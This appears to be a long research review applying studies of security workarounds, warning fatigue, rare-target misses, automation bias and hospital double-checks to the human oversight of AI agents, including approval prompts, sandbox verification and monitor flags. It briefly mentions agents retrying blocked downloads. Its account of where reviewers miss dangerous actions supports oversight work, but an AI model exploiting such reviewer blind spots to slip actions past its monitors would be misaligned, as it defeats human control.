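Eight people believed that the company had ignored security concerns they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that companies should treat shadow security as evidence of which rules don't fit the work, because staff who find a workaround stop complaining and the rule then appears successful. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that the workaround is safe enough to adopt.

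The counts show only how many people mentioned something, so they can't be converted into compliance rates. Participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and people with grievances about security may have been especially keen to talk. They all worked for one company, which may have had unusually poor tools.

### Six ways to excuse a violation

A neutralization is a justification that lets people who accept a rule break it without feeling guilty. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five of these justifications in 1957, and later researchers added more. In *Neutralization* (2010), Siponen and Vance tested whether six of them help explain security policy violations.

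They first asked 111 security specialists in Finland which violations were most common and significant. From the 54 replies they developed three scenarios, each about a named manager who breaks a rule to save time:

- Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can work while travelling.
- Seija leaves her workstation logged in so that colleagues can use it.
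- Hannu is away on business and gives a coworker his password because the coworker needs a file.

Respondents estimated the chance that they would do what Pekka did. People find this less embarrassing than reporting what they have done themselves, and everyone responds to the same facts. Respondents also rated statements expressing each technique, such as that it is all right to break the policy when in a hurry. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how each technique might sound at an AI company.

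| Technique | Belief behind it | Correlation with intention to violate | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Getting the job done matters more | 0.66 | "The whole team needs these results, so I'm starting the run." |
| Defense of necessity | There is no time or no real choice | 0.57 | "The launch review is at nine. We can't verify the sandbox now." |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Past good work makes up for it | 0.55 | "I've read every flag this month, so I can wave this one through." |
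| Denial of injury | Nobody will get hurt | 0.53 | "It's only a small test model." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The rule is unreasonable | 0.45 | "Whoever wrote this checklist has never run an evaluation." |
| Denial of responsibility | The rule is unclear or unknown | 0.34 | "Nobody told me the stop rule covers this kind of run." |

These correlations are strong for this kind of research. Higher loyalties correspond to 44% of the variation in intention, compared with about 8% for formal sanctions (a correlation of −0.28). Formal sanctions had no significant effect once the model included people's justifications.

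The ranking of the techniques is less certain. People who accepted one justification tended to accept the others, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.77, so the results can't show that appeals to loyalty are more influential than claims of necessity.

Overlap between the questions probably inflates these correlations too, since anyone who would copy the database as Pekka did is likely to agree that people may break the policy to get a job done. Siponen and Vance ran three tests for distortion from using a single questionnaire and found no serious problem. But one of the tests detects only correlations above 0.90, so it would miss a moderate distortion.

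The scenarios also involve other motives. Seija's manager tells her to stay logged in, so a respondent who would do the same might be obeying an order rather than excusing a violation. Such obedience is still relevant to containment, since an engineer may skip a check because a team lead asked for results by morning.

### A trial of countering the excuses

Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tried to talk employees out of their excuses for weak passwords. The trial took place at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates. The IT staff believed passwords weren't a problem, because software rejected any that broke the policy. Interviews with employees revealed that people were reusing passwords and basing them on names the software didn't recognize.

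Of the office's 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute training session. All 87 learned about the password policy, discussed their own habits and saw how to make a strong password that is easy to remember. For 66 of them, the trainer also explained why eight common excuses were unacceptable and demonstrated the damage weak passwords can do. The other 21 served as a control group. Both groups received the same questionnaire before and after the session, and 62 of the 66 people who heard the extra material completed it both times.

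After adjusting for the first questionnaire, the extra material accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's intention to use strong passwords, a medium-sized effect. It accounted for between 4% and 9% of the variation in acceptance of five excuses:

- denial of injury, 8.6%
- appeal to higher loyalties, 6.2%
- defense of necessity, 5.7%
- condemnation of the condemners, 5.3%
- denial of responsibility, 4.0%, a borderline result that would narrowly miss the usual two-sided test of significance.

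It had no clear effect on three others: that people are entitled to choose any password they like, that colleagues' passwords are worse, and that there are worse offences than a weak password. The control group had only 21 people, so the trial could easily have missed small effects.

The design has larger weaknesses. Employees chose sessions to fit their schedules, so the groups weren't random, although their answers before the training were similar. The researchers measured intentions and never examined the passwords. Employees also filled in the form before leaving the room, so they would have felt some pressure to reject an excuse they had just heard a trainer dismiss.

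A follow-up three weeks later found no significant decline in the effect, but only 20 people from the trained group answered, and nobody from the control group was invited. A large decline could go undetected in a sample that small, and the people who replied may have been the most enthusiastic.

The trial makes it plausible that answering specific excuses works better than explaining the policy alone. It is weaker evidence that the training would change what people do at the end of a long day, and no evidence that it would help with approval prompts. People choose passwords only occasionally and have time to think, whereas a developer answering the 60th prompt of the day may not think about the rule at all, and so may have no guilt to neutralize. Such training seems better suited to sandbox verification and stop rules, where people usually have to decide consciously to go ahead.

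### Do the justifications come first?

Neutralization theory holds that people justify breaking a rule before they break it, but they could equally break it first and justify it afterwards. Siponen and Vance's questionnaire measured beliefs and intentions at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Its statements about the ledger are about whether hard work "compensates for occasionally violating" the policy, which makes most sense to somebody who has already violated it. The shadow security interviews collected people's reasons after the event, so they can't show the order either.

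The theory behind the password training also allows for people to justify their behaviour after the fact. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel discomfort when their attitudes and behaviour conflict, and change one or the other to reduce it. Siponen and colleagues hoped this discomfort would lead employees to choose better passwords. But an engineer who has already skipped a verification can't change that, and can feel better by deciding the verification was pointless.

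In a Finnish-language dissertation at the University of Jyväskylä, Vestman concluded, more sceptically, that employees do not necessarily use neutralization techniques to justify security breaches. Some may see nothing to justify, particularly if everyone around them commits the same breaches.

Violations and the excuses for them most likely reinforce each other. Someone skips a check under pressure, nothing happens, and they reuse the excuse they came up with that evening the next time. If so, justifications explain why violations become habits better than they explain the first one. A company would then get more from discussing a skipped check within a day or two than from annual training. To test this, researchers would have to record people's beliefs before their first opportunity to break a new rule and then observe what they do. AI companies introduce new rules often enough to make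 such a study practical.

Some excuses are true. A person who waits months for access to a system has little choice but to borrow a login, and arguing against the excuse won't get them access sooner. When an engineer says that the verification tool doesn't work on the new cluster, the company should test the tool before trying to change the engineer's attitude. Once the tool is known to work, training has a fair chance of helping with the remaining excuses.

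## Laboratory experiments: repeated warnings, rare dangers and trust in automation

An operator who accepts a rule, has time to follow it and intends to do so can still let a dangerous action through. People pay less attention to a signal each time they see it, tend to miss things that rarely occur, and often rely on a machine's judgement instead of checking for themselves. Each of these tendencies can reduce the share of dangerous actions that operators catch, even when they follow the procedure every time.

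### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues write in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning on first sight and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If they match, the person relies on the remembered version and looks less closely at the new one. Because this process isn't deliberate, caring about security does little to prevent it.

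Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and continued to fall after that.

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 different security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary screenshots, and rated each warning's severity. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

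A day's rest restored about half of the attention people lost during a session. They made about a quarter of a fixation fewer with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 fewer over three repetitions, and had regained about 0.37 by the next day. As a result, they started each session with slightly fewer fixations than they had started the one before. The brain scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

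Half of the warnings changed their appearance between showings. They gained a symbol or a red background, or jiggled or grew as they appeared. Within a session, fixations on these warnings fell about a third more slowly than on the unchanging ones, but people's attention to them did not recover more overnight.

The scanner experiment showed people 160 warnings a day, more than most people see, and looking at a warning isn't the same as obeying it. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The students first had to pass a quiz on four permissions they should never accept, such as letting an app delete their photos or charge their credit card. The instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

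At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning design kept changing rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. With the fixed design, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 2.7%, but the average student saw 71 warnings in total, enough to produce most of the fall. A developer who answers a hundred approval prompts a day would exceed that total on the first day.

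At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, so they apparently hadn't stopped caring. Boredom may explain part of the decline, and so may learning that installing a risky app did no visible harm. Neither explains the 21-point gap between the groups, because both had the same dull task and the same lack of consequences.

Approving an agent's actions differs from this task, mostly in ways that make it harder. "Delete your photos" takes a second to understand, but a command can take a minute, so a jiggling box might get a developer to look at the command without helping them understand it. More than a third of the students' warnings were risky, so the students were often reminded what to look for.

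### Do harmless notices weaken real warnings?

Most approval prompts concern harmless actions, so a developer could learn to ignore the dangerous ones before ever seeing one. This probably happens when harmless and dangerous prompts look alike. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often reduced the share who noticed to about a third of its previous level. Approval prompts similarly present new commands in a familiar box.

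There is weaker evidence that people who get used to one kind of notice also ignore others that look different. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Sunshine and others in which people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and answered new ones the same way, even when the risk had changed. In a 2012 study by Krol and others, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. These explanations are weak evidence, because that exposure is a convenient excuse and people often don't know why they ignored something. A better test would show one of two groups harmless notices in a different design for a week, then compare how both groups respond to their first real warning.

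If operators ignore warnings because they resemble routine prompts, the prompt for dangerous actions should look nothing like the routine one. This works only if the software can identify dangerous actions and the special prompt appears less often than every hour.

### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" start ending their searches sooner.

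Detection can fall much further for things that hardly ever appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, described a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

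The players were apparently sensitive to how often each kind of item appeared. If reviewers of AI agents are too, a reviewer who often sees agents retry a blocked download could become good at spotting those retries but still overlook a kind of misconduct that has occurred only once.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well specialists found the same breast cancers in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test set where it was common.

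### How the decision threshold moves

Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and their willingness to call a case dangerous. A hit is a dangerous case that the reviewer reports, and a miss is one that the reviewer passes. A false alarm is a harmless case reported as dangerous. The hit rate, or catch rate, is the share of dangerous cases reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases reported.

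Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and zero means guessing. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before reporting a danger, and a positive value means a bias towards "harmless".

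The table shows an invented reviewer before and after dangerous cases become rare.

| | Dangers common | Dangers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Criterion | −(1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0 | −(0 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 |

This reviewer can still tell dangerous cases from safe ones as well as before, but now demands more evidence, so it misses half of the dangerous cases instead of 16%. When dangers are rare, most suspicious-looking cases are harmless, so a stricter threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. But it is a bad choice if one miss does far more harm than many false alarms.

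Experiments show much the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion for reporting one shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing here", while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. The direction of this shift is much less doubtful than its size. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported more extreme results, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

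They also describe a separate quitting threshold, how long a person searches before giving up. This may matter more for containment than for baggage screening, because a reviewer can stop reading a long trajectory before reaching the important part.

### Why most flags are false

When dangerous actions are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if its accuracy never changes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous actions and about 100 harmless ones.

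- Real dangers flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- Harmless actions flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

The monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly, but about eleven in twelve of its flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 92% of them.

A better hit rate hardly changes this, whereas a lower false-alarm rate changes it a great deal:

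| Monitor | Real dangers flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% hits, 1% false alarms | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% hits, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Even the first monitor makes the reviewer's job easier, because about one in twelve flagged actions is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all actions. Participants in the 2005 experiment missed 16% of targets when targets appeared at roughly that higher frequency. If a reviewer did equally well, the monitor and reviewer together would catch 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%, of the dangerous actions. That figure assumes the reviewer examines every flag, which becomes less likely as false flags accumulate.

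### Do expertise and feedback help?

Lyu and colleagues showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, who had to identify abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during the experiment. When participants learned after each image whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's reluctance changed significantly.

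The professionals were still much more accurate, with about 80% of answers correct compared with 68%. But more practice didn't prevent the shift, which occurred both in professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and in those who examined fewer than 500. Across many studies, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the threshold moved. Expertise therefore seems useful mainly because experts distinguish the cases better.

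Feedback worsened the problem in both papers. Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. If an AI company told reviewers every time they correctly dismissed a false alarm, it could make them less likely to report the next real problem.

Withholding feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because operators already know that real incidents are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people how often targets appear was enough to produce the effect. The professionals in their study were already biased towards "normal" when they began without feedback, possibly because of what they see at work.

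Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, review attempts that failed, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. People did find more rare targets after short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, or when they were falsely told that they had missed targets. Both methods also produced more false alarms, which suggests that they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without improving their ability to distinguish targets from other items.

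That may be acceptable for containment. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time or delays a run, and a company can decide how much delay it will tolerate. This is partly why it makes sense to plant known test cases among real flags.

Some people are also far better at finding rare targets than others. In a study of 40 people that Peltier and Becker describe, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes when only 10% of displays contained one. Visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and performance with common targets together accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better (correlation 0.79), although forcing people to slow down had not helped in earlier research. A company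 could select reviewers with tests like these, but it should first check that the tests predict who is good at reading an agent's logs.

Most of these tasks involve a quick look at a picture, whereas a reviewer judging a flag reads text, has a stated reason for suspicion and can ask a colleague. The shift in threshold could well carry over to flag review, since researchers have also found it when people match faces or watch for road hazards, but the exact miss rates are less likely to carry over.

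### Accepting a machine's advice or silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, without checking. The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. An operator risks an omission error by assuming that an agent is behaving because the monitor has raised no flag, and a commission error by clearing a flag because an AI triage agent called it benign.

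Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although a glance at the instruments would have shown the mistake.

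Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A monitor could likewise improve containment overall while making people worse at noticing the dangers it misses. The company should keep the monitor but not count on operators to notice what it overlooks.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine had failed. The scenario gave both readings and the reliability of each source. Students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad advice have usually failed to check the other information, rather than checked it and dismissed it. If so, a review screen that shows the relevant log entries beside the triage agent's verdict could help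 more than a reminder to check the log. The students had no competing tasks, though, so such a screen may help less on a busy shift.

### Does a second person help?

Skitka next compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the study, reports the same result for pairs.

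The experiment also compared three kinds of training:

| What participants learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the training about over-reliance made a statistically significant difference, and even that group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no significant difference, which is discouraging for companies hoping to solve the problem with a line of text in the approval prompt.

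The two students in each pair watched the same screen and saw the same messages from the aid, and each could assume that the other was checking. The result is therefore evidence against putting a second person in front of the same alert. It provides little evidence about independent checks, in which a second reviewer reads the log without knowing the monitor's verdict or the first reviewer's. With only 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs.

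Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a study of airline pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly affect performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

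*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the training reduced one kind of error by about a third.

### People supervising newer AI tools

More recent work suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the task and on who performs it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real jobs found much weaker bias or none.

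This is good news for AI companies, because their operators are mostly experts doing their own work. But an expert who has a stake in the job as a whole can still have very little stake in the 60th routine flag of the week.

Even people outside their own field don't always defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants first made their own identification, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far below Skitka's 65%, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer. The tasks differ too much to be sure, but a company could easily try having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the triage agent's. The experiment measured only errors of commission,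 so it can't show whether people notice what an AI fails to mention.

Effort also seems to affect whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling is simpler than judging an agent's actions, and a test in which 1,053 people approved or refused commands is closer to that task. But the difference in effort could be much larger in containment, where accepting the triage agent's verdict may take one click and disputing it may mean reading several hours of activity.

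## Watching people at work: compliance in hospitals, cockpits and security centres

Hospitals and airlines require steps similar to those used to contain AI agents, and researchers have counted how often staff carry them out. These counts avoid the main weakness of laboratory experiments because the staff know their jobs and the danger is real. Most of the counts measure compliance, and only a few show whether the steps caught any problems.

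### Second checks on children's medicines

In many hospitals, two nurses must verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. An AI company that requires a second engineer to approve a sandbox configuration or a risky action has a similar rule. The second check is no longer independent if one person tells the other what to expect. A nurse who hears "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" before looking at the syringe is more likely to see 5 milligrams of morphine.

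*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why nurses carry out or skip double-checks. In the observational work it cites, nurses performed the required check for about 50% to almost 100% of doses. But researchers often count a check as done when someone has documented it, and a signature doesn't show that the second nurse verified anything independently.

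One of the studies in their review shows how large that gap can be. In 2016, observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The observers recorded whether each check was independent or "primed", meaning one nurse had told the other something about what to find, such as the name of the drug.

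| What the observers saw | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was 1% by the hospital's own definition, although a count of signatures would probably have put it above 90%. Vague wording is unlikely to explain the low compliance, because the policy described the independent process in detail and included a flow chart. However, some nurses may never have read the policy.

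*Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found independent checks only 30% of the time at another children's hospital. The Sydney observers called a check independent only if every step they could see was independent, so different definitions may explain part of the difference.

The primed checks in Sydney seem to have achieved little. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Among doses that policy required nurses to double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 without. The counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the estimate is imprecise. After adjustment for other factors,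 double-checking could have cut the odds of an error by as much as 35% or raised them by as much as 21%.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something looks odd gets more attention than one who asks because policy requires it. Or nurses who ask when they don't have to may be more careful in other ways.

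Even a real second check can have a low catch rate. In a randomized simulation, Douglass and others planted errors in a task for 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to check singly. This is encouraging for second checks, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

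People can also skip most of a check and still notice most hazards. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check but spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards in the room. A company that measured only checklist completion would have learned very little about how well they noticed danger.

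Second approvals at AI companies closely resemble these checks. An engineer who writes "sandbox is fine, just need someone to approve it" has primed the reviewer in the same way. Staff would probably also skip approvals for the same kinds of reasons that nurses skip checks. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

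An AI company could make its checks independent more easily than a hospital can. Two nurses usually need to be in the same place with the same syringe, but a second engineer can inspect a configuration later, on another screen, without seeing the first engineer's conclusion.

### Washing hands over a long shift

Hospital staff should clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room. Like much containment work, this means repeating the same small step all day.

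In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (2015), Dai, Milkman and colleagues studied 4,157 caregivers, about two-thirds of them nurses, at 35 American hospitals. The data covered more than 13.7 million occasions when the caregivers should have cleaned their hands. According to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*, the caregivers wore radio badges, and units on the soap and sanitizer dispensers recorded whether they washed within a set number of seconds of entering or leaving a room.

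Dai and colleagues found that compliance averaged about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35% in the last. After adjustment for other factors, the drop was 8.7 percentage points. It was steeper when the work was more intense, and compliance recovered after longer breaks between shifts.

A larger data set shows a smaller decline. Steiny Wellsjo's *Simple Actions, Complex Habits* (2021) used a different monitoring company's records of 13,606 workers at 32 hospitals, covering 123 million occasions. Compliance fell by 5.9 points over a 12-hour shift. Both samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the estimates. The hospitals, workers or tracking systems probably differed.

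Steiny Wellsjo mainly studied habit. Compliance fell 43% less over a shift among people with high compliance than among those with low compliance, which fits the idea that habitual actions need little attention and so continue when people are tired. But habits depended on familiar surroundings. Compliance was 3.0 points lower when people covered a shift in another department, and 1.4 points lower when they returned from a long absence. Although rest between shifts helps, several weeks away seems to weaken the habit.

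This finding is useful for fixed actions, such as running a sandbox verification before each evaluation. An engineer who always runs the verification from the same launch screen may keep doing it when tired, and may be most likely to forget it after moving to a new cluster. With approval prompts, though, operators may get into the habit of clicking "approve".

The direction of the decline in hand hygiene applies to AI procedures better than its size does. Cleaning your hands requires no judgement, and people who skip it can carry on working. An approval prompt has to be answered, so fatigue would show up as careless reading rather than a missing answer. Hand hygiene is a better guide to steps that people can skip unnoticed, such as verifying a sandbox or opening a flag.

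### When monitoring begins and ends

The surveys suggested that people comply more when they expect others to notice violations. Hospital records are better evidence because they show what people did before and after their employer began tracking them individually.

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years. According to the team's 2015 conference abstract with the same title, units switched on the monitoring system at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends, such as a national hygiene campaign.

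Staff used dispensers about 28 times per bed per day in the 17 days before individual tracking and 46 times at its launch, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Workers without badges didn't change how often they used them. Dispenser use kept rising until the 20th month, then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month of tracking, which was still well above the level before tracking.

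These figures count uses of a dispenser, so they don't convert into a compliance rate. They also don't measure how well people washed. Someone who knows a dispenser is recording can press it and walk on, just as a developer who knows the company logs response times can wait three seconds and approve a command without reading it.

Units that already had better compliance gained more from monitoring, so managers who use tracking to fix a careless team may see less improvement.

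In nine units, individual monitoring ended but the dispensers kept counting. Compliance fell below where it had been before monitoring began. Dai suggested in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* (Washington University in St. Louis) that fear of penalties may have replaced people's own motivation, so that neither remained when the tracking stopped. But the researchers had no data on what people were thinking. Nine units is also a small group, and they didn't lose the system at random. A hospital that abandons a hygiene programme may have lost interest in hygiene in general.

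An AI company that starts recording who verified each sandbox can reasonably expect more verifications. It should be wary of ending the recording after six months on the assumption that good habits have formed.

### Barcodes on the wrong object

Many hospitals use barcode systems to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software warns if they don't match the prescription. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck, Telles et al., 2008) combined direct observation, interviews, a hospital's own analysis of possible failures, and logs of overridden alerts.

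Their research covered five hospitals. Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* reports that across nearly 308,000 medication administrations, nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients charted and 10.3% of medications. The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes.

The override rate understates how often people bypassed the check, because some workarounds never appear in the override log. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes two of Koppel's types. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, and they scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them on one cart. In both cases the software can record a correct scan even though nobody has checked the medicine against the patient.

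Poor process design caused most of the workarounds. Some medicines and patients had no barcode, some packages had several, and labels sometimes covered the code. A nurse giving an intravenous drug at night might have to wake the patient to scan the wristband. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations from many hospitals, also reports missing devices, unreliable networks and constant interruptions.

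More recent observations suggest that better software hasn't removed the problem. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, nurses left the computer in the corridor when they should have taken it to the bedside, memorized which medicines to give, and identified patients by bed number, which can lead to errors when a patient has been moved.

This is probably the hospital evidence closest to sandbox verification. In both cases, software accepts a record as proof that someone has checked a physical or technical fact, and a busy person can produce the record without checking. The engineer in the earlier example who copies last week's verification into a launch form is doing what the nurse does with a barcode on a cart. The causes are also similar, since a verification tool that fails on a new cluster is much like a wristband that won't scan.

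Koppel and colleagues recommended that hospitals revise their procedures until following them is easier than avoiding them. For an AI company, the first step would be to watch a few engineers launch evaluations, because the log will look fine even if they are working around the procedures.

### Drug warnings and security alarms

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. *Overrides of Medication-related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 warnings on two million outpatient medication orders. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the warnings. The researchers checked 600 of these overrides against patients' records and judged that, on average, 53% were appropriate.

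The average does not show a large difference between two kinds of warning that prescribers overrode equally often. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate, assuming the reviewed cases were typical.

| Warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |

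Prescribers were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings, but the override rates alone would make them look equally careless about both. Likewise, an AI company that learns that its reviewers dismiss 78% of flags knows almost nothing about their judgement until somebody re-examines a sample of the dismissed flags.

Most dismissals of allergy warnings were sensible. A recorded "allergy" may really have been an upset stomach, for example, or the patient may have taken the drug safely for years. Forcing doctors to obey such warnings would deny patients useful medicines. But frequent false warnings can also lead doctors to dismiss warnings out of habit, so a warning that is wrong nine times in ten can do harm even when doctors handle it correctly.

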